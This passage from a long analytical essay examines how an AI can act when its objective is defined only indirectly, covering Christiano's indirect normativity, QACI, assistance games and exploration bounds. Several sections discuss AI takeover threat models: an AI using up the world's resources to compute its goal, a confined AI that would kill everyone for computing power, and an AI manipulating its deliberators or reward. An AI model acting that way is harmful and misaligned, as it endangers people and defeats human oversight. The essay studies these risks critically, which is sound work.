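*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and very hard to compute. About one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers of that size is prime, so we can estimate the total very accurately without computing it. Someone could use this estimate to bet on the total's approximate size and be almost certain of winning, but it wouldn't help them bet on whether the total is odd or even.

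An AI can consider each conclusion that the deliberators might reach. Christiano argues that if it can follow any reasoning that people can, it will avoid whatever people suspect U would count as bad, such as torture. People haven't run the computation either, but they can be fairly confident that a decent person with time to think wouldn't end up favouring torture.

The AI can also reason abstractly that time, security and resources will help it raise U, whatever the deliberators want. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value of an action as how good he would judge it after idealized reflection. This leaves the deliberators to work out even the correct theory of choice. They need only be as wise as the AI, since a benefit the AI can't anticipate couldn't guide its choice anyway. Christiano expects an AI that is uncertain of their verdict to behave sensibly in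 the meantime.

Whether it would depends on what it can infer. Suppose the captain can fell an island's forest today for timber worth 10 under any verdict. The admiral might conclude that the forest should stay, in which case felling it loses 500, or that somebody should clear the land, in which case felling it gains 500. Let p be the captain's credence that the forest should stay, with the rest on clearing it. If he will never learn the verdict, felling is worth

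10 − 500p + 500(1 − p) = 510 − 1,000p

This is negative once p is above 0.51, so even a slight reason to think the admiral would keep the forest is enough for him to leave it standing. If he has no idea, p is 0.5, the two large figures cancel, and he should fell it for the timber. But if he has some chance of learning the verdict and could still clear the land afterwards, leaving the forest alone is worth 0.5 × 500 = 250 multiplied by that chance, which is more than 10 if the chance is above 4 per cent.

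The captain can therefore avoid a disaster by guessing slightly better than chance, or by keeping the forest until he knows. In 2012, critics doubted that Christiano's AI could rely on either.

### A definition too abstract to use

Wei Dai doubted that the AI could guess at all. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from some data, from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. Dai imagined giving the AI only a hash of the brain scans. The definition of H would begin with an exhaustive search to recover the scans from the hash, then continue as before, so U would be unchanged. The designers would still know that torture is probably bad according to U. But the AI couldn't learn this from the formal definition, because the hash would look like random noise. The designers know that the string came from a person, but the definition doesn't include that fact.

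Christiano answered that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, by imitating their reasoning or by asking them. Dai replied that the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and doubted that it could build one from raw scans with the computing power it was likely to have at first. It was also unclear what the AI could ask, since nobody knows how to formalize "torture".

Dai's doubt about the model of a human matters less for systems trained on large amounts of human writing, which can already predict what most people would say about torture. But such a system would still have to recognize that a mathematical object in its goal represents someone like the people described in that writing. Christiano also had doubts about this step, because it requires the AI to treat the living people around it as evidence about the output of an abstract program, and he wasn't sure that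 the available theories of decision-making would support that inference.

### Using up the world to find the answer

Another participant worried that an AI might "eat the universe" if it needed that much computing power to find out what U was. Suppose its results are proportional to the resources it has left. Acting on its best guess would achieve a share g of the best possible result, while computing the answer would use up a share c of its resources. It should compute the answer if

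1 − c > g

The less an agent can infer about its objective, the more of the world's resources it has reason to use up in learning what the objective is. If acting on its guess would achieve 80 per cent of the best result, it should use at most 20 per cent of its resources on finding out more, but if the guess would achieve only 1 per cent, it should be willing to use up to 99 per cent.

Vladimir Nesov used the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system whose goal is correct but so complicated that the system takes a long time to work out what the goal requires. The more uncertain such an AI is, the more it will pursue generic gains, sacrificing things it later discovers it values. Nesov feared that an AI with Christiano's goal might never leave this destructive phase. Dai was less worried, arguing that an AI able to see that taking over the world would serve its goal could probably also see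 that it should do so without destroying anything. Dai thought the AI was more likely to fail to do anything at all.

Dai's argument seems right for an AI whose plans depend on understanding people. But an AI could learn to build power stations and computers from physics alone, without having any view on what a simulated person would conclude. If computing the answer used up what people needed to live, waiting for it wouldn't protect them from such an AI.

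### Influence over the deliberators

If the deliberators simulate the AI, its choices may affect what they decide. This is a kind of acausal control, which is influence through an accurate prediction of a choice instead of through a physical signal. One commenter feared that the AI would use this control to make the simulated person output a definition that was easy to satisfy, much as the delivery drone lures its customer home.

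Someone in the same thread replied that the AI can't influence a program that doesn't listen to it, so the deliberators should take no input and avoid simulating the AI. An AI that pursues U has to be able to affect the value of U, but it shouldn't be able to affect the people who decide what U measures.

This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's version, in which the deliberators reward the AI for what they see it do. They could compromise by not modelling the AI until they know how to do so safely. One participant described the arrangement as a trade. The deliberators care about our world but can't act in it. The AI can, but it cares only about the number, so they give it a high number in return for making our world better. The danger is that a clever AI might get a high number while doing little to improve our world.

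In 2013 the post *an argument against indirect normativity* mentioned a further objection, which Christiano agreed was serious, but left out the details because they involved "basilisks" (threats from hypothetical AIs), a topic then banned on LessWrong. One reply was that blackmail is a danger for many kinds of AI, including those with directly specified goals. Another was that the deliberators could refuse to bargain until they understood how to do it well. That is reasonable advice, but the first deliberator, one person alone with an unlimited computer, might not see the danger in time.

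### Describing the wrong objective

An AI could fully understand the definition and still pursue something nobody wants. One commenter thought that a person shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become ill or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would make the box far more comfortable, but he admitted that someone who realized they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to serve themselves instead of us.

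*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that technical choices in the model are really ethical ones. For example, hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation, but the capacity to feel hungry also helps people sympathize with others. Designers would also have to decide whose brain to copy, at what age, and how long to run the simulation. The post points out that people have no useful intuitions about the last of these choices, even though they have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years.

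### The 2021 definition

Christiano later replaced the definition, partly because an AI powerful enough to matter might still be unable to reason about the old one, and partly because hypothetical people might reach different conclusions from real ones. The new version is in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report mainly about getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. The appendix assumes that an AI can already do this for straightforward questions about what will happen, and defines a utility function as follows:

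1. A person asks the AI what would happen to them over the next day under each action it is considering. They then choose the future version of themselves whom they would most trust to decide next. For example, they might prefer the version who has eaten to the one who has missed a meal.
2. That future person chooses the next delegate in the same way. The AI has to predict the choice, because it can't yet ask.
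3. The process repeats many times, and the delegates gradually become wise enough to judge the distant future.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like most.

Under the report's new definition, the AI only has to keep people safe, gain influence that it can use flexibly, and use it for them once they know what they want. It doesn't have to predict the last delegate's opinions in any detail. Flexible influence is useful for a wide range of goals, and any AI that competes for power will have to be good at reasoning about it. This definition therefore relies mostly on abstract reasoning, while easy questions about food and safety supply the content that the 2012 definition left the AI to discover. It assumes that an AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it pursues complicated plans, and that people will accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them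 to make up their minds.

Small errors could build up along the chain. If each daily choice had one chance in 10,000 of going permanently wrong, only about a third of chains would still be on course after 30 years. The report's reply is that people already run this risk, since they decide every day what sort of person to be tomorrow.

Manipulation is harder to deal with, because its victims may not notice it. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person devotes their life to making paperclips. The suggested remedy is to compare many possible futures that look equally good to the person today. In almost all of them the person saw a different advertisement and doesn't care about paperclips, so the AI can discount the one where they do. But this remedy can give the wrong answer. If most possible mixtures of air would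 slowly drive people mad, the AI would discount the futures in which they stay sane. It therefore also needs a presumption in favour of the conditions that people are adapted to.

Dai then objected that the chain of delegates might lead to somebody in a very improbable future. An AI seeking power has to predict only likely futures, so it might be unable to answer questions about an unlikely one. Christiano answered that the delegates should closely resemble the people who will really exist, and that the AI would reason about them only in general terms.

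Some of this improbability is harmless. A future in which the AI locks the door may be improbable only because the AI doesn't plan to lock it, and any planner has to consider actions it will reject. The objection is stronger if the favoured delegate lives in a world that differs from ours in ways the AI had no reason to study. Choosing a favourite from many possible worlds makes this more likely, because the best one is often unusual.

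Dai also asked how the AI would get the last delegate's opinion about a decision made long before, since that person would be busy with their own life. Putting a copy of them in a simulation and explaining the situation would bring back the hypothetical people that Christiano wanted to avoid. Christiano suggested asking people only what they want for their own future. If the AI predicts it won't be able to provide what they want, it can choose a different action now. But he conceded that this could fail if the delegates noticed an early mistake and kept quiet, because correcting it would mean they never existed.

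### QACI

Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the organization Orthogonal, has proposed tying the description to a real event. The plan's name, QACI, stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It works roughly like this:

1. Before anyone starts the AI, a computer generates a random file of several gigabytes. The file is so long that an identical one is very unlikely to exist anywhere else.
2. A user looks at the file. If it contained a readable question, the user would write an answer, but in reality it contains only noise.
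3. The AI's goal refers to what the user would have answered if the file had asked for a good way to score actions.
4. That answer becomes the question in another imagined run of the same interval, so the user can continue their own work. This repeats until an answer begins with an agreed phrase meaning that the user has finished, followed by a formula that gives every action a score.
5. The AI outputs one action that it expects to score well, and then stops. Leake expects this action to build and launch a better AI.

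The interval ends before the AI exists, so the AI can't tamper with it, and the designers choose the first question, so the AI can't pick one that would manipulate the user. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson define mathematically how to find the file within a description of every possible world. Their method favours simple, fast ways of extracting the file. It also prefers matches that are close in time, in case an attacker plants copies elsewhere to redirect the AI to a different user.

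Taken literally, the definition requires the AI to compute the history of the universe. Leake replies that people often answer similar questions without simulating that history. For example, anyone who knows a boy called Shinji can say whether he is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. The AI could also ask people for help. This resembles Christiano's answer to Dai, but Leake and Persson also plan to give the AI a great deal of data about its surroundings to help it work out which world the formula refers to.

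Leake's AI cares only about finding an action with a high score, not about the world. Leake accepts that the AI would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for the problem. The designers must therefore confine it so strictly that it can affect the outside world only through its one action. Confinement protects people while the AI is working out the answer. In Christiano's 2021 version, the AI's own concern for people's safety is meant to protect them during this time.

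A reader of the formal version complained that it had too much mathematics and too little explanation of its purpose, including why it used cryptographic signatures. A more serious criticism is that the plan gives one user enormous power. *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* acknowledges this but considers it acceptable, because the aim was always to carry out the user's values. It adds that if the people in the interval wanted to maximize diamonds, QACI would do so. Critics reply that people given control of the universe might not keep the values they have in ordinary life, and some would rather point the AI to a process of public discussion than to one person's reflection.

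### What an agent has to be able to infer

The captain's thresholds were low because the possible loss was 50 times the value of the timber. If the forest were worth only 20 either way, against 10 for the timber, he would need a credence above 0.75 that it should stay to justify leaving it standing. With equal credences, waiting would be only as good as felling even if he were certain to learn the verdict. A vague description can therefore keep an agent from very large mistakes while giving it little help with ordinary choices.

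The agent also has to know which things are like the forest. With the hashed definition, it has no reason to think that U depends on forests more than on gravel, or that protecting either would raise U more than destroying it. If it doesn't expect to learn more, the possible gains and losses cancel, and it will use whatever is convenient. If it does, it has the same reason to preserve everything, including the fuel it needs to keep running, which would produce the inaction that Dai predicted.

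Abstract reasoning can guide an agent that knows its objective only by a description, but only if the description lets the agent separate things it can safely use from things it might regret destroying. The agent can do this without knowing what the objective is. For example, a captain who knows only that the admiral is human can reasonably expect the admiral to approve of burning coal and sparing the islanders.

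## What each method costs a bounded agent

The captain can quickly fill in the nine entries in his table, but an agent with thousands of candidate objectives, each needing a long plan, may run out of time before it has worked through them. Branching requires the agent to list the candidates and plan for each one. It also requires data about the world, since the agent can't rate a plan without knowing what the plan would lead to. Abstract reasoning avoids most of the listing and planning, but an agent preparing for any possible objective can need far more data than one working from a list.

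### How branching grows

Branching takes the least computation when an agent will learn nothing more about its objective, because the agent can plan once, for the average of the candidate objectives. An agent that expects to learn its objective needs more computation. The captain could wait for the envelope and plan only for the order inside, but to decide whether waiting is worthwhile he must know how well he could do under every possible order, which takes a thousand plans if there are a thousand orders.

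Evidence that arrives gradually makes this much worse, because a plan has to cover every possible sequence of observations. One yes-or-no clue a day produces 1,024 possible sequences after ten days and more than a billion after thirty. The agent can treat some sequences alike because they leave it with the same credences in the same situation, but this doesn't always reduce the number of cases enough.

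In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli studied an assistant that sees everything a person does but doesn't know which of a finite list of goals the person has. They proved that choosing the assistant's best actions over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast method for these problems, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

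*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the full proof, which turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. In a row of switches, the person sets the odd-numbered ones at random and the assistant sets the even-numbered ones. The person's hidden goal is a clause such as "switch 1 or switch 2 is on", drawn at random from a list. The assistant scores 1 if the clause is true at the end and 0 if it isn't.

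Suppose there are two switches, and the clauses are "at least one is on" and "at least one is off". The assistant can always score 1 by setting switch 2 the opposite way to switch 1. Now change the clauses to "1 is on or 2 is on" and "1 is on or 2 is off". Whenever switch 1 is off, only one clause can be true, and the assistant doesn't know which one matters, so the best average is 0.75. With hundreds of switches and clauses, it is extremely hard to tell whether a perfect score is possible. An assistant that knew which clause mattered would have an easier task, because it would only have to track whether that clause was true yet.

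Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. They also study a model in which the assistant offers help at each step and the person can ignore it without penalty. For example, the assistant might open doors ahead of somebody walking through a building. Finding the best strategy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple one does well. The assistant tracks the goals it has not ruled out and offers the help that suits those with the highest combined initial probability.

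Every refusal at least halves the total probability of the goals still on the list. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that probability, the refusal rules them out. If it suited goals with less than half, the person's own action did too, and only the goals that fit that action remain. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the person will refuse at most nine offers, however long the walk. In some buildings, no assistant can do much better. If every junction splits the remaining goals in half, any assistant facing 1,024 goals will be refused five times on average.

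Fern and colleagues tested assistants based on this idea in two game-like environments and on finding folders on a computer. Looking further ahead improved the results slightly but took significantly more computation. Their guarantee applies only if wrong help is harmless, so it doesn't cover cases like a ship sailing the wrong way.

An assistant has a harder problem if the person's actions have no agreed meaning and the two must work out a code as they go. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study this problem over many rounds, where only the person sees each round's preference. The number of possible pairs of strategies grows exponentially with the number of preferences. If there are ten possible preferences, and the person and the assistant have five actions each, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs.

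The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching through all the pairs, and over many rounds they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case limit, so an assistant may do much better with people whose actions are easy to interpret.

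### Data for any objective, or for a list

So far the agent has known how its world works. Suppose instead that the captain has to chart an unfamiliar sea before his orders arrive, and can't survey any more afterwards. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) ask how much surveying he needs if the orders could be anything. Their agent explores a world with S states and A actions in episodes of H steps, without rewards. It then receives a reward function and must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

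The method sets up a task for each state and step, with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. By practising these tasks, the agent learns to reach every state it can reach with reasonable probability. It ignores states it can hardly ever reach, since they make little difference to any objective. It then explores using a mixture of the policies it has learned, and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. With these estimates, it can plan for any reward function without exploring further.

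Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prepare an agent for N tasks instead. Their agent also explores without rewards, giving itself a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions. Afterwards it sees samples of the rewards that each task would have given along the way, and has to find a good policy for every task. Leaving out constants and other logarithmic factors, the two papers prove these bounds on the number of episodes:

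| What the agent prepares for | Enough for their method | Needed by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Any objective (Jin and colleagues) | H⁵S²A/ε² | H²S²A/ε² |
| N listed tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | log N × H⁵SA/ε² | log N × H²SA/ε² |

Both terms here leave out the horizon and the accuracy. In a world with S = 1,000 states and A = 10 actions, the term for any objective is S²A = 1,000² × 10 = 10,000,000. For a list of N = 1,000 objectives, the term is SA × log N = 10,000 × 6.9, or roughly 70,000. These figures are not numbers of episodes, but they show how differently the two requirements grow.

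To prepare for any objective in an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the agent must know ten million probabilities, one for each combination of current state, action and next state. To plan for a single objective, it doesn't need every probability to be accurate, because many small errors cancel out when it averages over where an action might lead. But if the objective can be anything, it might reward exactly the states whose probabilities the agent has overestimated. Jin and colleagues therefore use an exponentially large set of objectives to prove their lower bound.

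Lengthening the list requires little extra data. Going from a thousand objectives to a million only doubles the term, to about 138,000. The saving disappears when log N reaches the number of states, which in this example takes about 10⁴³⁴ objectives.

### Tighter bounds

Later work has reduced the powers of H. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that preparing for any objective takes at least about H³S²A/ε² episodes, which matches what the best known method needs. The bound applies to worlds whose rules may change from one step of an episode to the next. The advantage of having a list of possible objectives therefore can't come entirely from inefficient methods for the general case.

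For a list of moderate length, *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already reached a leading term of H³SA/ε², the same as for a single objective. But the bound also has a second term, H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, this second term is the larger one unless ε is below about 10⁻¹⁵. Ridel and Cohen reduce it to H⁴S²A/ε by reusing data that earlier methods discarded. This raises the threshold to 1/(HS), or 0.0001, which is still very strict when the total reward can be as high as 10.

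The next table uses the same world and again leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Accuracy ε | Any objective, best known method | A list, Zhang and colleagues | A list, Ridel and Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| 0.01 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| 0.001 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The older method for a list has the better guarantee at coarse accuracy, and the saving is much smaller than comparing 10,000,000 with 70,000 suggests. These are worst-case guarantees that can require a trillion voyages, far more than any captain could make. An agent therefore usually has to rely on the world being simpler than a table of unrelated probabilities.

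*Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) works out how much exploration such structure can save. It assumes that a formula with d unknown numbers gives all the probabilities, so what the agent learns in some states helps it predict what will happen in others. When d is larger than H, the agent can prepare for any objective in about H⁴d²/ε² episodes, however many states there are. With d = 20 and H = 10, H⁴d² is 4 million, compared with 10 billion for H³S²A.

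Even a short list of candidate rewards can require a lot of data. In *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that gets one of M reward functions at random in each episode and never finds out which. It must infer the candidate functions from unlabeled rewards. With S states and A actions, the data it needs can grow as (SA) raised to a power proportional to √M, which is faster than any polynomial in M. The small amount of data needed for a list in the task-agnostic setting depends on knowing which task each reward belongs to.

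### Cheap data and expensive plans

The agent can use the same survey for every objective on its list, but Jin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both plan separately for each reward function. A standard planning method, value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step, it considers every action in every state and averages over every state that might follow. In the example world with 10 steps, that takes 10 × 1,000 × 10 × 1,000, or 100 million, calculations per objective. A thousand objectives take 100 billion, and a million take 100 trillion. Going from a thousand objectives to a million therefore multiplies the planning by a thousand, while the leading term for data only doubles.

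To cover every possible reward function, Zhang and colleagues divide the range of each reward into M equal parts and choose one representative function for each combination. The agent has a reward for every state, action and step, so there are M to the power HSA combinations. In the example world, HSA is 100,000, so with M = 10 the list has 10 to the power 100,000 entries. The data requirement depends on the logarithm of that number and is about H⁶S²A²/ε² episodes, but no agent could write out the list, let alone plan for each entry.

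A long list of possible objectives doesn't matter if somebody will reveal the right one, because the agent can then ignore the others and plan once. But if the agent has to compare actions before then, as the captain does when he decides whether to refuel, it has to shorten the list or find a way to plan for many objectives at once.

### Computing once and reusing the result

Many objectives differ only in how much weight they give to the same few things. Suppose every order the captain might receive concerns grain delivered, letters delivered and days at sea. He can work out once how each route affects these quantities, and multiply by the weights later.

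| Route | Tonnes of grain | Letters | Days at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Islands | 50 | 60 | 14 |

Under one order, a tonne of grain is worth 1, a letter 0 and a day −2, so the coast is worth 80 − 20 = 60 and the islands 50 − 28 = 22. Under another, a letter is worth 1, grain 0 and a day −1, so the coast is worth 20 − 10 = 10 and the islands 60 − 14 = 46. The captain doesn't have to study the routes again for each new order.

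In reinforcement learning, the rows of this table are called successor features. If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w, then the value of a policy π is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Here φ lists the features at one step, w lists the objective's weights, and ψ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Learning ψ takes experience or planning, but using it for another objective only requires multiplying it by that objective's weights.

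This also makes branching take much less computation. A captain who gives the two orders equal credence and will learn nothing more can average the weights and find that the coast is worth 35 and the islands 34. If the captain will read the order before choosing, they can take the better route under each order, for an average of (60 + 46)/2 = 53. A thousand orders would need two thousand such multiplications.

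The stored policies may not include the best one for a new objective. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines successor features with generalized policy improvement to address this. In each state, the agent looks up the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains that the result is at least as good as every stored policy, and can be better because the agent may switch between them. But if the new objective is to relight a lighthouse that neither stored route passes, both routes are worth nothing, so the guarantee doesn't help. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) addresses which policies to store so that the agent can do as well as possible on new objectives.

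More recent systems try to learn the features and a family of policies together. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains on data without rewards and can then produce approximately optimal policies for a wide range of reward functions, with no further learning or planning. When the agent receives a reward function, it has to find the feature weights that best fit that function. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), if some combination of the learned features reproduces the reward exactly, the usual fitting method finds it and the resulting policy is optimal.

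If no combination of features can express the task, the fit misses part of it. An order to deliver grain without disturbing a seabird colony becomes an order to deliver grain if no feature records the birds. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold in this case. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses an alternative, forward-backward representations, which learn a compressed description of the states each policy will visit and can in theory represent any reward function. In practice, though, compression loses some information, and an agent that doesn't know its objective has to choose what to leave out before it knows which details matter.

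### Ten to the power 400 possible houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the possible goals in another way. The researchers built a version of the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house, but only the person can see the plan. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations with ten types of block (counting air). There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had used fewer than 20. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each mistake.

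Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common trial-and-error learning algorithm. It could build a house when it was given the plan, but was little help otherwise. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. They think this happened because it had to learn what the person wanted and what to do about it at the same time, from a very noisy signal.

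AssistanceZero separates these tasks. It extends AlphaZero, the chess program, with a neural network that also predicts the person's next action and which type of block belongs at each location. It searches through possible sequences of actions, using these predictions to simulate the person and estimate the reward. It represents its prediction of the goal with about 11,000 probabilities, ten for each location, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. If the predicted probability that an empty spot should be brick is 0.7, placing a brick there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability is 0.4, the expected reward is −0.2, so the program should leave the spot alone.

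The researchers tested the assistants on new houses with a simulated person who had learned to imitate real players.

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training did not change the results, so the network had already learned what it could from the search. Like successor features, this method does its planning computation in advance. It also needed memory, since a version that couldn't remember earlier actions gave no useful help.

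With a more realistic simulated person, AssistanceZero reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Sixteen real people then built houses alone and with each assistant. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human assistant's at 4.0, and needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. For example, when a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed others.

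This is good evidence that an agent can branch over a huge number of objectives without listing them, but it depends on the objectives having a convenient form. A house earns points block by block, so the average score over all possible houses depends only on the probabilities at each location. Suppose instead that a bridge is worth nothing until it is complete, and the person is equally likely to want it at either of two sites. Every plank then has a 0.5 probability of being wanted, and you can't tell from those probabilities alone that ten planks at one site are worth more than five at each.

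### When to branch

Laidlaw and colleagues note that some kinds of help require much less knowledge of the goal than others. An assistant can dig a foundation knowing very little about the house, but has to know exactly what the person wants before adding the final decorations. This suggests combining the two methods by first taking any step that abstract reasoning supports, then branching only where the candidates disagree enough to justify the effort of working them out. The captain should load fresh water without consulting his list, because water helps under every order and takes no time. He should use the list to choose between extra guns and extra sails.

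The agent can estimate the most that branching might gain before it does the work. If a₀ is the action it would otherwise take, the gain can't be more than

Σᵢ pᵢ × [ max_b Uᵢ(b) − Uᵢ(a₀) ]

This is the regret of a₀ under each candidate, averaged by credence. For a captain who intends to refuel, it is 24, the most he should pay the clerk to reveal the order. If the calculation would delay the ship enough to lose 25 points, he should refuel without doing it. Even if he knows only that refuelling is never more than 30 points worse than the best action, he knows that branching can't gain more than 30.

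The estimate can rule out branching as a waste of effort, but it can't confirm that branching is worthwhile. Suppose the calculation uses up 10 points. With the original credences, the captain would lose those points only to confirm that refuelling is best. With a credence of 0.9 in the northern order, and the rest divided equally, the calculation would lead him to sail at once and gain 18.5 points. A captain who already knows the threshold of 0.74 can tell these cases apart immediately, which is another reason to do a calculation once and keep the result.

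An agent that makes the same kind of choice repeatedly also has to count every time it could use the answer. Suppose the default action loses 2 points each time and working out the candidates takes effort worth 20 points. An agent that considers each choice separately will never branch, and will lose 200 points over 100 choices. An agent should branch if it expects to face the choice more than ten times.

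The rule also fails if the supposedly safe first step destroys something that matters under one of the candidate objectives. Digging a foundation is a reasonable start for nearly any house, but not if the person might want to keep the garden. Before taking an irreversible step, the agent should check at least the candidates that could make it a serious mistake.

A less obvious failure comes from judging a first move by the best score possible afterwards under each candidate. Suppose the clerk charges 1 point to open the envelope early. If the order is to go north, a captain who knows this gets 100 by sailing at once and 99 by paying the clerk first. The other two orders give the same scores if he takes the best action for each. Paying the clerk is therefore a mistake under every candidate, so the rule gives no reason to branch. But the captain doesn't know the order, and paying the clerk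 raises his expected value from 76 to 99. Abstract reasoning could tell him that information is useful, but not whether it was worth paying 1 point or 30 for it.

The same thing can happen when there is nothing to learn. The clauses are again "1 is on or 2 is on" and "1 is on or 2 is off", but now the assistant sets both switches. If it knew which clause it had to satisfy, it could score 1 whichever way it set switch 1, because it could set switch 2 to satisfy the clause. If it doesn't know, it is certain to score 1 with switch 1 on, but has only an even chance with switch 1 off.

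To avoid these mistakes, the agent has to rate a first move by what it can do later with the knowledge it will actually have then. This is easy with two switches. Fern and colleagues expect that looking ahead a little would also be enough for an assistant that can ask questions. But in long problems, where early choices limit later ones and evidence about the goal comes late, checking whether the agent can safely skip the branching can be as hard as doing the branching.

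## Objectives that are missing from the list or not yet settled

Looking ahead helps an agent only if its list includes the true objective. The captain's list has three orders, and his credences in them add up to 1. Suppose the envelope holds a fourth order, "take on no fuel here", perhaps because the port is neutral and refuelling there would break a treaty. Under this order, refuelling scores 0 and sailing in either direction scores 100.

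If this order deserves credence q and the credences in the other three are scaled down in proportion, sailing north is worth 50(1 − q) + 100q = 50 + 50q, and refuelling is worth 76(1 − q). Refuelling is worth less than sailing north once q exceeds 26/126, or about 0.21. If taking on coal would start a war and score −1,000 under this order, the threshold drops to 26/1,126, or about 0.023.

| Credence in "take on no fuel" | Sail north | Refuel, if forbidden fuel scores 0 | Refuel, if it scores −1,000 |
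|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 76 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 75.2 | 65.2 |
| 0.05 | 52.5 | 72.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 68.4 | −31.6 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 57 | −193 |

A captain who branches over the original three orders will refuel whatever q is, because the fourth order isn't on his list. A captain who reasons abstractly will also refuel, because he thinks fuel helps with any order an admiralty might give and hasn't considered orders like the fourth. Agreement between the two methods is therefore little reassurance, since the same oversight can mislead both.

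Adding "something else" to the list doesn't fix this, because an unlisted order could just as well be "take on all the coal you can". The captain needs some idea of how often unexpected orders forbid refuelling. Suppose one envelope in 20 has held an unexpected order, and unexpected orders that don't forbid refuelling favour neither action. Even with the penalty of 1,000, he should still refuel unless more than about 45 per cent of unexpected orders forbid it.

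The captain may also be able to protect himself with less loss by waiting in port without taking on coal. Suppose waiting is worth 60 under either sailing order, 100 under the harbour order and 70 under the no-fuel order. On the original list it is worth 68, which is 8 less than refuelling. With the penalty of 1,000, waiting beats refuelling once q passes about 0.007 and beats sailing north until q reaches 0.375. Waiting works here because the captain can still take on coal tomorrow, but it would not protect him against an unlisted order to leave at once.

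### Evidence that fits none of the candidates

Evidence may not expose a missing order, because Bayes's rule only compares the candidates an agent already has. Suppose the captain hears that somebody has told the coal merchants to keep their barges away from his ship. He would expect this with a probability of 0.01 under either sailing order and 0.02 under the harbour order, since a ship in harbour burns less coal. His credences become 0.42 for north, 0.25 for south and 0.33 for the harbour. The best clue that he shouldn't refuel therefore makes him keener to do it, because the expected value of refuelling rises from 76 to 80 while that of sailing north falls from 50 to 42.

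If he had started with a credence of 0.01 in the no-fuel order and thought the message 90 per cent likely under that order, the message would have raised his credence to 0.43. Sailing north would then beat refuelling by 67 to 46, even without the penalty.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, try to make robots notice when nothing on their list fits. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives mentions the distance to the table. An ordinary learner would ask which candidate explains the push best. Bobu and colleagues' robot also estimates how well any of them explains it, using the model

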